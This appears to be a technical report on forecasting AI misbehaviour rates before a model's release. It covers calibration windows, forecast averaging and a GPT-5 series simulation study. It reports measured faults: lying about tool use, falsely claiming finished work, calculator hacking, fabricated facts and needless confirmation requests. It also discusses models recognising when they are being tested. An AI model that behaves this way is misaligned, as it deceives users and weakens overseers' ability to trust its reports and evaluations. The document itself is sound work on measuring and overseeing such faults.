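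Recent data are an even better choice when the cost of labelling limits the number of examples. Thomas and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model to classify software vulnerabilities with a fixed number of labelled examples. Taking them all from the latest year, instead of from all earlier years, raised accuracy in the following year by 2.6 percentage points on average. The trade-off between recency and sample size hardly applies here, because the number of examples is the same either way. A developer who has far more recent traffic than the graders can label is in a similar position.

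Recent evaluations matter more in some subjects than in others. The researchers also trained language models on either all past web text or only the last five years of it, and used earlier evaluations to predict which would do better the next year. The latest evaluation correctly predicted the better model 97% of the time. On general web text, a five-year-old evaluation was right only 51% of the time, no better than chance. On biomedical and other scientific papers, old evaluations were about as good as new ones.

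These results concern only changes in inputs. The study doesn't measure how quickly results for one model stop being useful for predicting its successor. The 19 models are also old by now, although two GPT-5.6 models showed the same loss of accuracy with age on the two datasets used to test them.

### Predicting levels and predicting rankings

A developer deciding whether a fault is rare enough to permit a release needs to know how often it occurs, but a developer choosing between two models only needs to know which will do better. Suppose two models will score 60% and 58% next month. Forecasts of 55% and 53% are both five points too low but rank the models correctly. Forecasts of 58.5% and 59% are much more accurate but rank them in the wrong order.

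Thomas and colleagues used this distinction to explain a puzzling result. With monthly data, persistence predicted scores better than the historical mean but was worse at choosing the best model. For each dataset and period, they split the forecast error for model i into two parts:

error for model i = average error over all 19 models + remainder for model i

The average error is the same for every model, so only the remaining error affects their ranking. This average error is common to the models that a single method forecasts, unlike the error shared by several forecasts of one quantity. The table shows how much each method reduced the error of the historical mean, before and after the researchers removed the average error.

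| Method and data | Reduction in total error | Reduction in remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence, yearly | 35.1% | 25.5% |
| Chronos-2, yearly | 37.1% | 23.0% |
| Persistence, monthly | 19.8% | 3.3% |
| Chronos-2, monthly | 38.2% | 23.3% |

Most of the monthly gain from persistence came from tracking changes that affected all the models, such as a month with harder examples. Chronos-2 also improved predictions of the differences between models, which determine their rankings. Using its forecasts to choose models led to better choices than using the historical mean, with both yearly and monthly data.

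The best window for ranking models can be much longer than the best window for estimating how well one model performs. If harder tasks lower two models' success rates by ten points each, the difference between the rates stays the same. Old results then remain useful for comparing the models, even though they are misleading about either model's current success rate. To compare two models, Han and colleagues apply the adaptive window to the difference between the models' errors on the same examples, so a change that affects both equally does not shorten the window. To choose among many models, their method compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

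Rankings do eventually change, however. On a task of sorting preprints by subject, the historical mean chose Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years that Thomas and colleagues tried to predict, but the thinking version of Qwen3-32B was the best model in 10 of them. Llama had done better on the early material, and those years kept Llama's average higher long after Qwen had overtaken it. With yearly data, methods that accounted for time roughly halved the share of choices that were more than two percentage points worse than the best available model.

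### Shifts that no window of old data covers

Choosing a window helps only if some of the past resembles the future. Even Pesaran and Timmermann's theory assumes no further break between the last observation and the one being forecast. A new release can violate this assumption, and so can a change of settings in an existing system, as when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026.

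*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measures how much damage a change of settings can do to conformal prediction. Conformal prediction uses past examples with known answers to produce sets of possible answers that contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In its simplest form, it records the probability the model gave to the correct answer in each past example and finds a threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose probability reaches the threshold. The guarantee holds no matter how good the model is, but only if the new questions and the probabilities the model gives come from the same process as the old ones.

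The researchers tested eight small open models on four benchmarks in 12 settings, which combined three levels of numerical precision (lower precision saves memory) with four temperatures. They calibrated the threshold in one setting and used it in another. The questions came from the same source throughout, and the models' training did not change.

A threshold chosen at one temperature can exclude the correct answer at another. Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. With a threshold of 0.15, the prediction set contains the first three. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Only two answers now meet the threshold. If the third was correct, the set no longer contains it, although the model still ranks the answers in the same order.

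The next table shows how often the sets contained the correct answer when the models ran at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5. The target was 0.90, and the figures are averages over the eight models.

| Calibration data | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Same setting | 0.902 | 0.912 |
| Another setting, average | 0.639 | 0.827 |
| Another setting, worst case | 0.508 | 0.789 |
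| All 12 settings pooled | 0.686 | 0.818 |

On MMLU-Pro, sets that should have missed one answer in ten missed more than a third on average, and about half in the worst case. Pooling hardly helped because most of the pooled data came from other settings, although some came from the correct one. Pooled calibration can still be right on average if the deployed system switches among the same settings in the same proportions, but it gives no guarantee for any single setting.

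The direction of the error is hard to predict. On DBPedia-14, a test of sorting encyclopedia entries into categories, Qwen2.5-7B's sets contained the correct answer 91% of the time with matching settings and 95% with mismatched ones. On a fourth benchmark, about actions on a mobile phone, the average effect was small. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple order of settings for predicting how harmful a given change will be. They tested only small models on tasks with a fixed list of answers, so the errors may differ in size for a large system writing free text.

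Some methods did restore the 90% rate in nearly every case. One is to calibrate separately in each setting and use the most cautious threshold, which makes the sets larger and less useful. On DBPedia-14, Gemma-2-2B's sets grew from 3.5 categories to 6.0 on average, out of 14. A second method estimates the current setting from the model's outputs. On MMLU-Pro, it gave Qwen2.5-7B sets with 9.5 answers on average, compared with 6.2 for calibration in the correct setting. These sets almost always contained the correct answer, but only because they left out so few answers. Both methods require calibration data from every setting the system might use, so they protect only against changes that the developer has anticipated.

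For an entirely new system, the number of relevant past measurements, n, is zero, so the error in the trade-off formula becomes d² + 1/m. More old data reduces only the 1/m term. To reduce the rest of the error, the developer has to run the new system before release, under conditions as close as possible to those its users will meet.

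## Averaging forecasts from several calibration windows

A developer who measures a deployed system has to decide how much old data to use in a forecast. Instead of choosing a single length, the developer can fit the same model to several stretches of history that start at different dates and all end today, then average the forecasts. Pesaran and Timmermann proposed this method, and Pesaran and Pick worked out when it helps.

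Suppose a developer has 100 weekly measurements of a fault rate, each with a noise variance of 1, and ten weeks ago the average rate changed by 0.5. By the trade-off formula for a single window, the mean of the latest ten measurements has an expected squared error of 0.100, all from variance. The mean of all 100 has a bias of 0.45 and a variance of 1/100, so its expected squared error is 0.213.

Averaging the two forecasts halves the bias to 0.225, which contributes 0.051 to the error. The variance is

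(1/10 + 1/100 + 2 × 1/100)/4 = 0.0325

The third term arises because both windows contain the latest ten measurements. When one window lies inside another, the covariance of their means is one over the length of the longer window. The total error is 0.083, lower than the 0.090 for the best single window, and the developer could identify that window only by knowing the size of the break.

The average does better because of how it weights the measurements. Each of the latest ten gets a weight of 0.055 and each of the other 90 gets 0.005, so 45% of the total weight is spread over the 90 older measurements. A single window with about the same bias would contain only 18 measurements and have a variance of 0.056.

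The next table repeats the calculation for other breaks. The last column averages all 91 windows from 10 to 100 measurements.

| Size of break | Latest 10 | All 100 | Best single window | Average of the two | Average of all 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.213 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.820 | 0.099 | 0.235 | 0.565 |

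Averaging the forecasts from the two windows beats using either window alone when the break is between about 0.19 and 0.58. After a break of 1, the average has more than twice the error of the short window, because half of its weight is on the long window's forecast, which is badly out of date. Averaging all 91 windows does worse than averaging the two after any sizeable break, because most of the 91 are long.

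Pesaran and Pick prove that the averaged forecast always has less bias than the forecast from the longest window, as long as that window starts before the break. The averaged forecast usually has more variance. In their calculations with 100 observations, they compared averaging forecasts from windows one observation apart with using all the data. Averaging raised the squared error by less than 0.01 when there was no break, and lowered it by 0.19 to 0.39 after a break of 1.

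They also compared averaging with estimating the date of the break and dropping all data before it. In simulations, averaging had the lower error for breaks of up to 0.75, while dating the break did better for a break of 1, which is easier to find. On weekly returns of 20 stock index futures, averaging had a typical error about 3% lower than dating the break, a statistically significant difference for 8 of the 20. But its error was only 0.2% lower than when using all past data, and not significantly lower for any index, because weekly returns are so noisy that the choice of window hardly matters.

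### Evidence from electricity prices

Electricity prices are a better test because researchers can check 24 forecasts a day over several years. In a day-ahead market, traders bid around noon for every hour of the next day. Researchers had usually picked the length of the calibration window by convention. *Size Matters* (Fezzi and Mosetti, 2020) lists studies that used nine months, ten months or a year.

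*A note on averaging day-ahead electricity price forecasts across calibration windows* (Hubicka, Marcjasz and Weron, 2018) introduced window averaging to electricity price forecasting. In its tests, averaging forecasts from windows of 28 to 728 days gave better results than selecting one "optimal" length, and averaging a few carefully chosen windows was better still.

Uniejewski and Maciejowska (2022), in *LASSO Principal Component Averaging*, tested the idea on four markets. Their model is a regression for each hour of the day, using earlier prices, the day of the week, and published forecasts of demand and, where available, wind and solar power. They fitted it to each of the 673 window lengths from 56 to 728 days and forecast 916 days, from June 2017 to the end of 2019. The table shows how much each method reduced the mean absolute error relative to the 728-day window.

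| Forecast | Germany | Nordic countries | Spain | PJM (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56-day window | 9.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% | −11.1% |
| Best single window, chosen with hindsight | 12.5% | 3.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Average of all 673 windows | 10.2% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 1.1% |
| Average of six windows | 13.9% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 3.1% |

The six windows were 56, 84, 112, 714, 721 and 728 days long. Averaging their forecasts beat the best single window, chosen in hindsight, in all four markets. The comparison slightly favors the six windows because earlier work on some of the same markets had suggested those lengths. Uniejewski and Maciejowska warn that a set that works in one market may not suit another.

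Averaging six windows did better than averaging all 673 for the same reason as in the worked example. Only 57 of the 673 windows are 112 days or shorter, so an equal average gives them 8% of the weight, whereas the set of six gives them half. The long windows are also nearly identical, so the hundreds of extra windows add almost no independent information. For a plain mean of stable data, the errors of a 727-day and a 728-day window have a correlation of 0.999, compared with 0.28 for a 56-day and a 728-day window.

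European electricity prices rose sharply in 2022 and became much more volatile, creating large structural breaks in the data. Serafin and Nitka (2025), in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, compared the same three approaches over the period 2021 to 2024 and added an improved version of a method that selects similar past days. For each new forecast, this method searches the last two years for the days most like the one ahead and fits the regression only to those days. In the European markets, it judges similarity by recent electricity prices, expected demand not covered by wind and sun, and the prices of fuel and emission permits. To choose how many similar days to use, it finds the number that would have worked best for each day in a past validation period, makes a forecast with each of those numbers, and averages the results.

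The table shows typical errors (the square root of the mean squared error) in euros per megawatt-hour, or dollars for New England.

| Market and year | One 728-day window | Average of six | Average of all 673 | Similar past days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2022 | 50.5 | 43.8 | 45.1 | 41.9 |
| Germany, 2023 | 29.3 | 23.9 | 27.2 | 22.6 |
| Germany, 2024 | 36.8 | 34.8 | 34.5 | 34.0 |
| Spain, 2022 | 31.2 | 29.4 | 30.3 | 28.9 |
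| Spain, 2023 | 19.3 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Spain, 2024 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 14.5 |
| New England, 2022 | 22.8 | 21.9 | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| New England, 2023 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 12.8 |
| New England, 2024 | 14.8 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 13.2 |

Averaging all 673 windows gave better forecasts than the single window in all twelve combinations of market and year, including those from 2021, by 2% to 11%. Averaging six windows improved on the single window by more in most cases, up to 18%, but was 3% worse in New England in 2024. The larger average is therefore safer, though the smaller one is usually more accurate. Selecting similar days was the best of the four methods in eleven of the twelve cases.

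Serafin and Nitka attribute most of the similar-days method's accuracy to averaging, because their simplified versions, which make only one forecast, did worse. But in their results, the choice of days seems to have mattered at least as much. A single forecast fitted to the 182 most similar days beat the average of six windows in ten of the twelve cases. In Germany in 2023, it reduced the error from 29.3 to 22.9, and averaging over different numbers of days reduced it only slightly further, to 22.6. In Spain in 2022, the clearest exception, most of the improvement came from averaging.

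Another way to find relevant history is to look for breaks in it. Nasiadka, Nitka and Weron (2022) used a change-point detection algorithm to select past periods resembling current conditions, and fitted their models only to those periods. On German prices, this was more accurate than the original similar-days method.

Smaller errors did not always lead to better decisions. Serafin and Nitka simulated a battery owner who uses the forecasts to buy electricity in a cheap hour and sell it in an expensive one. In New England in 2023, the average of six windows had an error 10% lower than the single window's, but the owner would have earned $218 using the average and $295 using the single window. Profit depends on picking the right pair of hours, and a forecast can be closer to most prices but still lead the owner to a worse pair.

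### Weighting and compressing the forecasts

A forecaster can give more weight to windows whose recent forecasts were more accurate, instead of weighting all windows equally. *Selection of Calibration Windows for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron, 2018) found that in three markets such weights almost always beat equal ones, but usually by very little. Uniejewski and Maciejowska found the same when they weighted their six windows by errors over the previous 182 days. The improvement rose from 13.9% to 14.7% in Germany and changed by less than 0.2 percentage points elsewhere.

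Weights are more useful when one window fails completely, though they may not be enough. In one of the PJM tests by Marcjasz and colleagues, a model fitted to only 28 days predicted some absurd prices. Its mean absolute error was 68.4, compared with 3.3 for the 728-day window. An equal-weight average of six windows, including the 28-day one, had an error of 13.8, and error-based weights reduced this only to 10.4. When the shortest window was 56 days instead, both averages had an error of 3.1. A median would probably have avoided the problem too. Even the short windows in an average need enough data to produce a usable model, and a regression with many coefficients needs more data than a plain mean.

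Ordinary regression cannot reliably estimate weights for 673 nearly identical forecasts. Uniejewski and Maciejowska tried two remedies. The first is LASSO, a regression that penalizes large weights and sets most of them to zero, so only a few windows remain. The second is principal component analysis, which replaces the 673 forecasts with a few uncorrelated mixtures that capture most of their differences. Their own method combines the two by extracting 20 mixtures and then using LASSO to choose among them.

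Before extracting the mixtures, the method subtracts the average of the 673 forecasts for each hour and divides by their spread. The regression therefore estimates adjustments to the simple average. If the penalty removes every mixture, the forecast is the simple average plus at most a constant correction scaled by the spread. This is a cautious way to estimate weights, given that estimated weights often forecast less accurately than equal ones.

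The combined method reduced the error of the 728-day window by an average of 10.3% across the four markets, compared with 9.9% for the equal average of six windows and 6.6% for the average of all 673. It was clearly better than the six-window average only in Germany. Its main advantage is that nobody has to choose the windows by hand. LASSO alone did nearly as well (9.7%) with a strict rule for setting the penalty, but with a looser rule it raised the error in PJM by 21%.

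These methods used 182 days of hourly prices, or 4,368 outcomes, to estimate each new set of weights. They are unlikely to work for a developer with a few dozen weekly fault rates. An equally weighted average of forecasts from one or two short windows and one or two long ones is more realistic.

Window averaging also improves forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of possible prices. Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, tested this in Germany and Spain from 2022 to 2024. They scored the forecasts with a measure that extends the absolute error to probability distributions. For three methods of constructing the distribution, averaging over four windows lowered this error by 5% to 10%. But in Spain, averaging made one of the three methods slightly worse at predicting a battery's profits.

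Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski (2023), in *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach*, compress the 673 forecasts for the same purpose. They found that using up to six mixtures improved accuracy, whereas earlier work had recommended only one, essentially the average forecast. In their method, disagreement between the windows can also affect the width of the predicted range. This makes sense after a recent change, when short windows have begun to reflect it but long ones have not.

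### When the change comes after the data end

Like Pesaran and Timmermann, Pesaran and Pick assume that no break occurs between the last observation and the outcome. This assumption is essential because each window's bias is the size of the break times the share of the window's data from before the break. If the break comes after the last observation, that share is 1 for every window, so averaging the windows does not reduce the bias.

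In the worked example, suppose the average rate is stable for all 100 weeks, then rises by 0.5 just before the week the developer wants to forecast. All three forecasts have a squared bias of 0.25. The expected squared error is 0.350 for the latest ten measurements, 0.260 for all 100 and 0.283 for their average. The short window was included to protect against a break, but here it only adds noise. The expected squared error cannot fall below 0.25 with any number of windows and any weights that add up to one.

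Electricity forecasters are less exposed to this problem because they see new prices every day. A jump makes the first forecasts inaccurate, but the next day's regression uses the new price as an input, and the short windows gradually fill with new data. A developer releasing a new AI model has to forecast before any data from after the release exist, which is when a jump is most likely.

The rate of lying about tools jumped between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.2's weekly rates had varied randomly around a steady level, a two-week window and a twenty-week window would both have forecast about that level, and so would their average. All three would have missed the whole jump, as the persistence forecast did. Close agreement between the windows would have shown only that the old model's rate was steady. A method that sets the width of its range by how much the windows disagree would have given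 a narrow range just before the jump.

If the long windows include even older models, the forecasts will differ, but the new model's jump still shifts all their errors by the same amount. An average might then be more accurate if, say, some older model happened to lie about tools more often than GPT-5.2. That would be luck, since none of the windows contains information about what changed in GPT-5.4. Selecting similar past data has the same limit, because the replies still come from old models even when a developer picks conversations that resemble the expected traffic.

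Window averaging is more promising for following a model after its release, when the traffic changes but the model does not. Williams and colleagues found weekly changes within a single model's deployment, which the method could try to track. The studies of window averaging described here all concern economics, finance or electricity, not AI behaviour. The closest evidence is that exponential smoothing performed well on the monthly test scores in Thomas and colleagues' study. Pesaran and Pick found that smoothing depends heavily on how fast the weights decline, whereas averaging over windows is less sensitive to the length of the shortest window.

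In the first weeks after a release, the developer, unlike electricity forecasters, knows exactly when the break happened. Ten weeks in, the developer faces the choice in the worked example, which is whether to use only the new model's data or to average in the forecast from a window that includes the old model's. Averaging is better if the release changed the rate by less than about 0.58 standard deviations of the weekly noise. For a fault found 40 times in a weekly sample of 100,000 replies, that means a change of fewer than four per 100,000. With the same sample size, the jump in lying about tools was about ten standard deviations, so the developer should drop the old model's data as soon as the new rates come in.

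## Misbehaviour rates in the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues simulated several GPT-5 releases and published their forecasts next to the rates measured afterwards. Their tables also include the persistence forecast and, for some faults, a forecast from hard-prompt scores, so readers can test whether averaging the forecasts would have helped.

### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

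1. Draw conversations at random from recent traffic with the old model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live one.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of fault and count how often the fault occurs. This rate is the forecast.
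5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and everything before it comes from the user and the old model. The simulation therefore leaves out how users would adapt to the new model over a longer exchange. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All come from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excludes business accounts, temporary chats, traffic from other companies' software, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates describe only part of what the models do.

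Eleven of the 20 categories are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, graphic violence and replies that encourage emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern misalignment, such as lying about tools, falsely claiming to have finished work, and asking for needless confirmation. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, and improved the simulation after the release. They registered new forecasts on April 20 and began looking at the real rates on April 21. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

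### Predicting the direction of change

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a fault will become more or less common. To predict this, Williams and colleagues compared simulated rates for the old and new models. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for hard-prompt scores. With the misalignment categories included, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

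Three of the six failures of the hard-prompt scores were ties. None of the models failed any of the extremism prompts, so that test could not predict a change, although the real rate changed considerably at every release. In the ten cases without a tie, the hard-prompt scores were right seven times and the simulation nine times. When small changes count too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard-prompt scores in 16. The simulation did better in both comparisons, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

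Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale across 60 category-release pairs. A high correlation is easy to get when the relative frequencies of faults change little between releases. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the persistence forecast.

### The registered tests

The team registered three hypotheses. They expected the simulation to beat both the persistence forecast and the line fitted to hard-prompt scores. They also expected no new kind of misaligned behaviour to occur in more than about 3 of 100,000 replies.

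For the first two hypotheses, they scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of faults. If the true rate is q and the forecast is r times as high, the forecast's score per reply is worse than a perfect forecast's by about

q(r − 1 − ln r)

The part in brackets depends only on the ratio r. The penalty for a forecast that is off by a factor of 2 is therefore a hundred times as large for a fault that is a hundred times as common.

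The simulation scored better than persistence in 11 of the 20 categories but worse on average, with a one-sided p-value of 0.66. Three categories largely decided this result. The simulation scored much worse on calculator hacking and worse by an even wider margin on fabricated facts, which the model presents as true although its reasoning marks them as untrue. The simulation's forecast was 127.2 fabrications per 100,000 replies and persistence's was 267.7, while the actual rate was 322.3. The simulation's advantage on lying about tools was almost as large. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average score.

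Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller ratio error than the persistence forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, the persistence forecast assumes that rates stay the same, so the categories that changed most are necessarily those where its error was largest. A developer also couldn't select these categories before release, because the changes would not yet be known.

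The simulation beat the hard-prompt line in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat this result as confirmatory. After seeing the outcomes, they found an error in how they had calculated the hard-prompt forecasts, and fixing it improved those forecasts. They also corrected the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, which had been mistyped as 74 instead of 267.7. The typo had favoured the simulation over persistence.

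| Version of the forecasts | p-value against persistence | p-value against hard-prompt line |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, still blind to the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the team had expected. A new fault at the registered threshold would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, and almost never fewer than ten times. The conclusion therefore depends on the audit noticing any fault that appears at least ten times. The only evidence that it does is calculator hacking, a fault new in GPT-5.1 that an audit of simulated replies would have found before that release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so it is weak evidence of how well the audit detects rare faults.

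### Errors from the environment and from old conversations

Running GPT-5.4 on its own traffic lets one split each forecast error in two. On the log scale,

ln(forecast / real rate) = ln(forecast / rate on own traffic) + ln(rate on own traffic / real rate)

Here "rate on own traffic" is the simulated rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from its own deployment. The first term on the right is prefix error, which comes from using conversations with an older model. The second is environment error, which comes from differences between the simulated and live systems. The two errors can cancel, so measuring them separately is the only way to detect them when, for example, old conversations make a forecast 30% too low and the environment makes it 43% too high, leaving the forecast almost exactly right.

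Environment error was the largest source of error in the worst predictions, such as the one for calculator hacking. OpenAI calls this good news because it expects a simulation to be easier to improve than a forecast of what users will ask. That seems right for faults in the sampling software, but it is less clear for tools, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation.

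To test how well tools can be simulated, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex. A second model simulated the tools' responses, and a judge compared the real and simulated endings of each record to decide which was real. At first, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the second model the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the share to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

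That figure is lower for more recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulated version won 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The judge had changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the lower figures may reflect a better judge rather than a worse simulation.

### Which conversations to replay

Williams and colleagues based their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2 conversations from December 11 to January 31. They measured the real rates from March 12 to March 26, so even the newest conversations were almost six weeks old when measurement began. They had chosen a long window to get broad coverage and average out seasonal changes, but later concluded that using the most recent traffic might have been better.

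The misbehaviour rate in the median category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. In categories above the 75th percentile for variation, the change between models was larger. Recent conversations may therefore help predict typical misbehaviour, but the largest changes come with a new model.

This evidence is indirect. The study reports no forecasts from a shorter window, and OpenAI changed system prompts during those weeks. Some of the weekly variation must also be chance. If the 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations were spread evenly, each week had about 27,000, and a fault with a rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would appear about three times a week. Chance alone could easily produce one case in one week and five in another, a fivefold difference in the rate.

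A developer with as much traffic as OpenAI can draw all 200,000 conversations from the last week, so its sample can be both large and recent, though it would lose seasonal variety. But a better calibration window reduces only prefix error, so it would have done little to improve the forecast for calculator hacking.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested the extreme case of old public conversations by replaying about 100,000 from WildChat with five OpenAI models. Their forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. That is too imprecise for most decisions about a single fault, but it can separate common faults from rare ones. Replaying the conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. In the main study, forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted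 which of two models would have the lower fault rate 63.9% of the time.

WildChat forecasts were worst for faults involving tools and longer tasks, which are rare in chats from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these faults as for the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all misalignment categories, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Outside auditors also cannot see a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average misalignment error only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

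### Whether the model recognises the simulation

Real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or as a test. It classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as a test, compared with at least 98.9% of records from each traditional evaluation. Between 1.2% and 26.8% of the model's reasoning in alignment tests explicitly mentioned an alignment evaluation, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. The rate in simulated traffic was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic.

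The rest seems to come partly from ordinary accidents. When Williams and colleagues posted the study on a forum, a commenter wrote that models tend to mention tests when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, in both real use and simulation.

Results for newer models working as coding agents are less reassuring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so the gap may partly reflect differences between them. Astra received 53% fewer serious misalignment flags than Sol, and 57% fewer on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. Stated awareness of a test therefore does not explain Astra's lower flag rate, but a model can also recognise a test without saying so.

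### Averaging the GPT-5.4 forecasts

For GPT-5.4, the simulation and persistence forecasts cover all 20 categories. The next table compares the two forecasts with their equally weighted average on the log scale, calculated from the published rates. The last two rows show the study's own score as total loss relative to perfect forecasts, in thousandths.

| Measure of error | Simulation | Persistence | Equal average |
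|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared log error | 0.753 | 0.578 | 0.543 |
| The same, without calculator hacking | 0.310 | 0.537 | 0.340 |
| Mean absolute log error | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.554 |
| Median error, as a factor | 1.47 | 1.53 | 1.60 |
| Loss on the study's score | 2.35 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| The same, without calculator hacking | 1.61 | 1.54 | 1.12 |

The average of the two forecasts has a mean squared log error 6% lower than persistence's and 28% lower than the simulation's. Its 0.035 lead over persistence is far too small to trust, because the standard error would be about 0.19 even if the 20 categories were independent. Its mean absolute error is barely lower than the simulation's, and its median error is larger than that of either forecast.

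The average of the two forecasts is more accurate than both in only one of the 20 categories, claims of first-hand experience. In 16 categories, both forecasts miss in the same direction, 11 times too low and 5 times too high. In three, one forecast is too high and the other too low. In the last, help with violent wrongdoing, the simulation's forecast of 15.9 is exactly right. The average can still have the lowest mean squared error because neither forecast is consistently better, and averaging reduces the largest errors of each. The simulation is closer in 11 categories and persistence in 9.

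The log errors of the two forecasts have a correlation of about 0.63, so together they are about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasts. Nearly all of the correlation comes from mistakes the forecasts share, because with 700,000 replies, random variation in the counts adds only about 0.01 to the mean squared error.

With hindsight, the best weight on the simulation is 0.32, which lowers the mean squared log error to 0.528. Without calculator hacking, the best weight is 0.84, and the simulation alone does better than the equal average. Leaving out only the category in which the model's reasoning mentions that it is under evaluation, which occurred in about 15 of 700,000 replies, lowers the best weight to 0.13. The best weight depends too much on single categories to be a guide to the next release.

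Whether averaging helped also depends on which errors matter most. On the study's own score, which gives common faults the most influence, the average beats both forecasts even when calculator hacking is excluded. The two forecasts failed on different common faults, the simulation on fabricated facts and persistence on lying about tools, and Hendry and Clements expect averaging to help in this situation. For a developer who cares about the total number of faulty replies, the case for averaging is therefore stronger than the squared log errors suggest.

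### Adding the hard-prompt forecast

The line fitted to hard-prompt scores gives a third forecast for nine kinds of disallowed content. All three forecasts err in the same direction for seven of these, too low for six and too high for one. The table gives mean squared log errors.

| Forecast | All nine categories | Without extremism and non-violent wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.28 | 0.13 |
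| Persistence | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Hard-prompt line | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Equal average of all three | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Median of all three | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The line's forecasts were far too low in the two categories where GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt. It predicted 0.1 per 100,000 replies for extremism, where the real rate was 4.6, and 0.7 for non-violent wrongdoing, where the real rate was 11.4. A developer could have spotted this problem before release, because a test with no failures cannot show how far the real rate is below the test's detection limit.

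The median reduces the error from these two forecasts, but it does no better than persistence. Even with the two categories excluded, the simulation alone beats every combination in the table. A third forecast does not help because it is less accurate than the others and usually errs in the same direction.

### What the forecasts have in common

Simulation and persistence both rely on GPT-5.2's traffic from December and January, so both miss any later change in what people ask for. Replies that encourage emotional dependence are a possible example. GPT-5.2's rate was 12.6 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.4's simulated rate on the same kind of conversations was similar, at 10.6, but its real rate was 32.1. The conversations may have changed, or the live environment may have brought out behaviour that the simulation did not.

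The hard-prompt line also depends on earlier GPT-5 models. If the relationship between hard prompts and ordinary use changes with a new model, all the points on the line are out of date.

All the forecasts cover the same 20 categories and the same filtered part of ChatGPT. A fault that appears mainly in conversations with attached files would be missing from both the forecasts and the measured rates. GPT-5 Thinking also graded both, so any faults it consistently misses are absent from both. The errors calculated here don't account for either problem, so the true shared error could be larger.

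Environment error can affect only the simulation. For calculator hacking, persistence gave 11.0, which was also too low, but by a factor of 3.2 instead of 21.

### Other releases

A single release provides only 20 errors, and a change in users or software can affect many of them at once. The study's comparison of directions also includes rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only for nine kinds of disallowed content. These rates give the following mean squared log errors.

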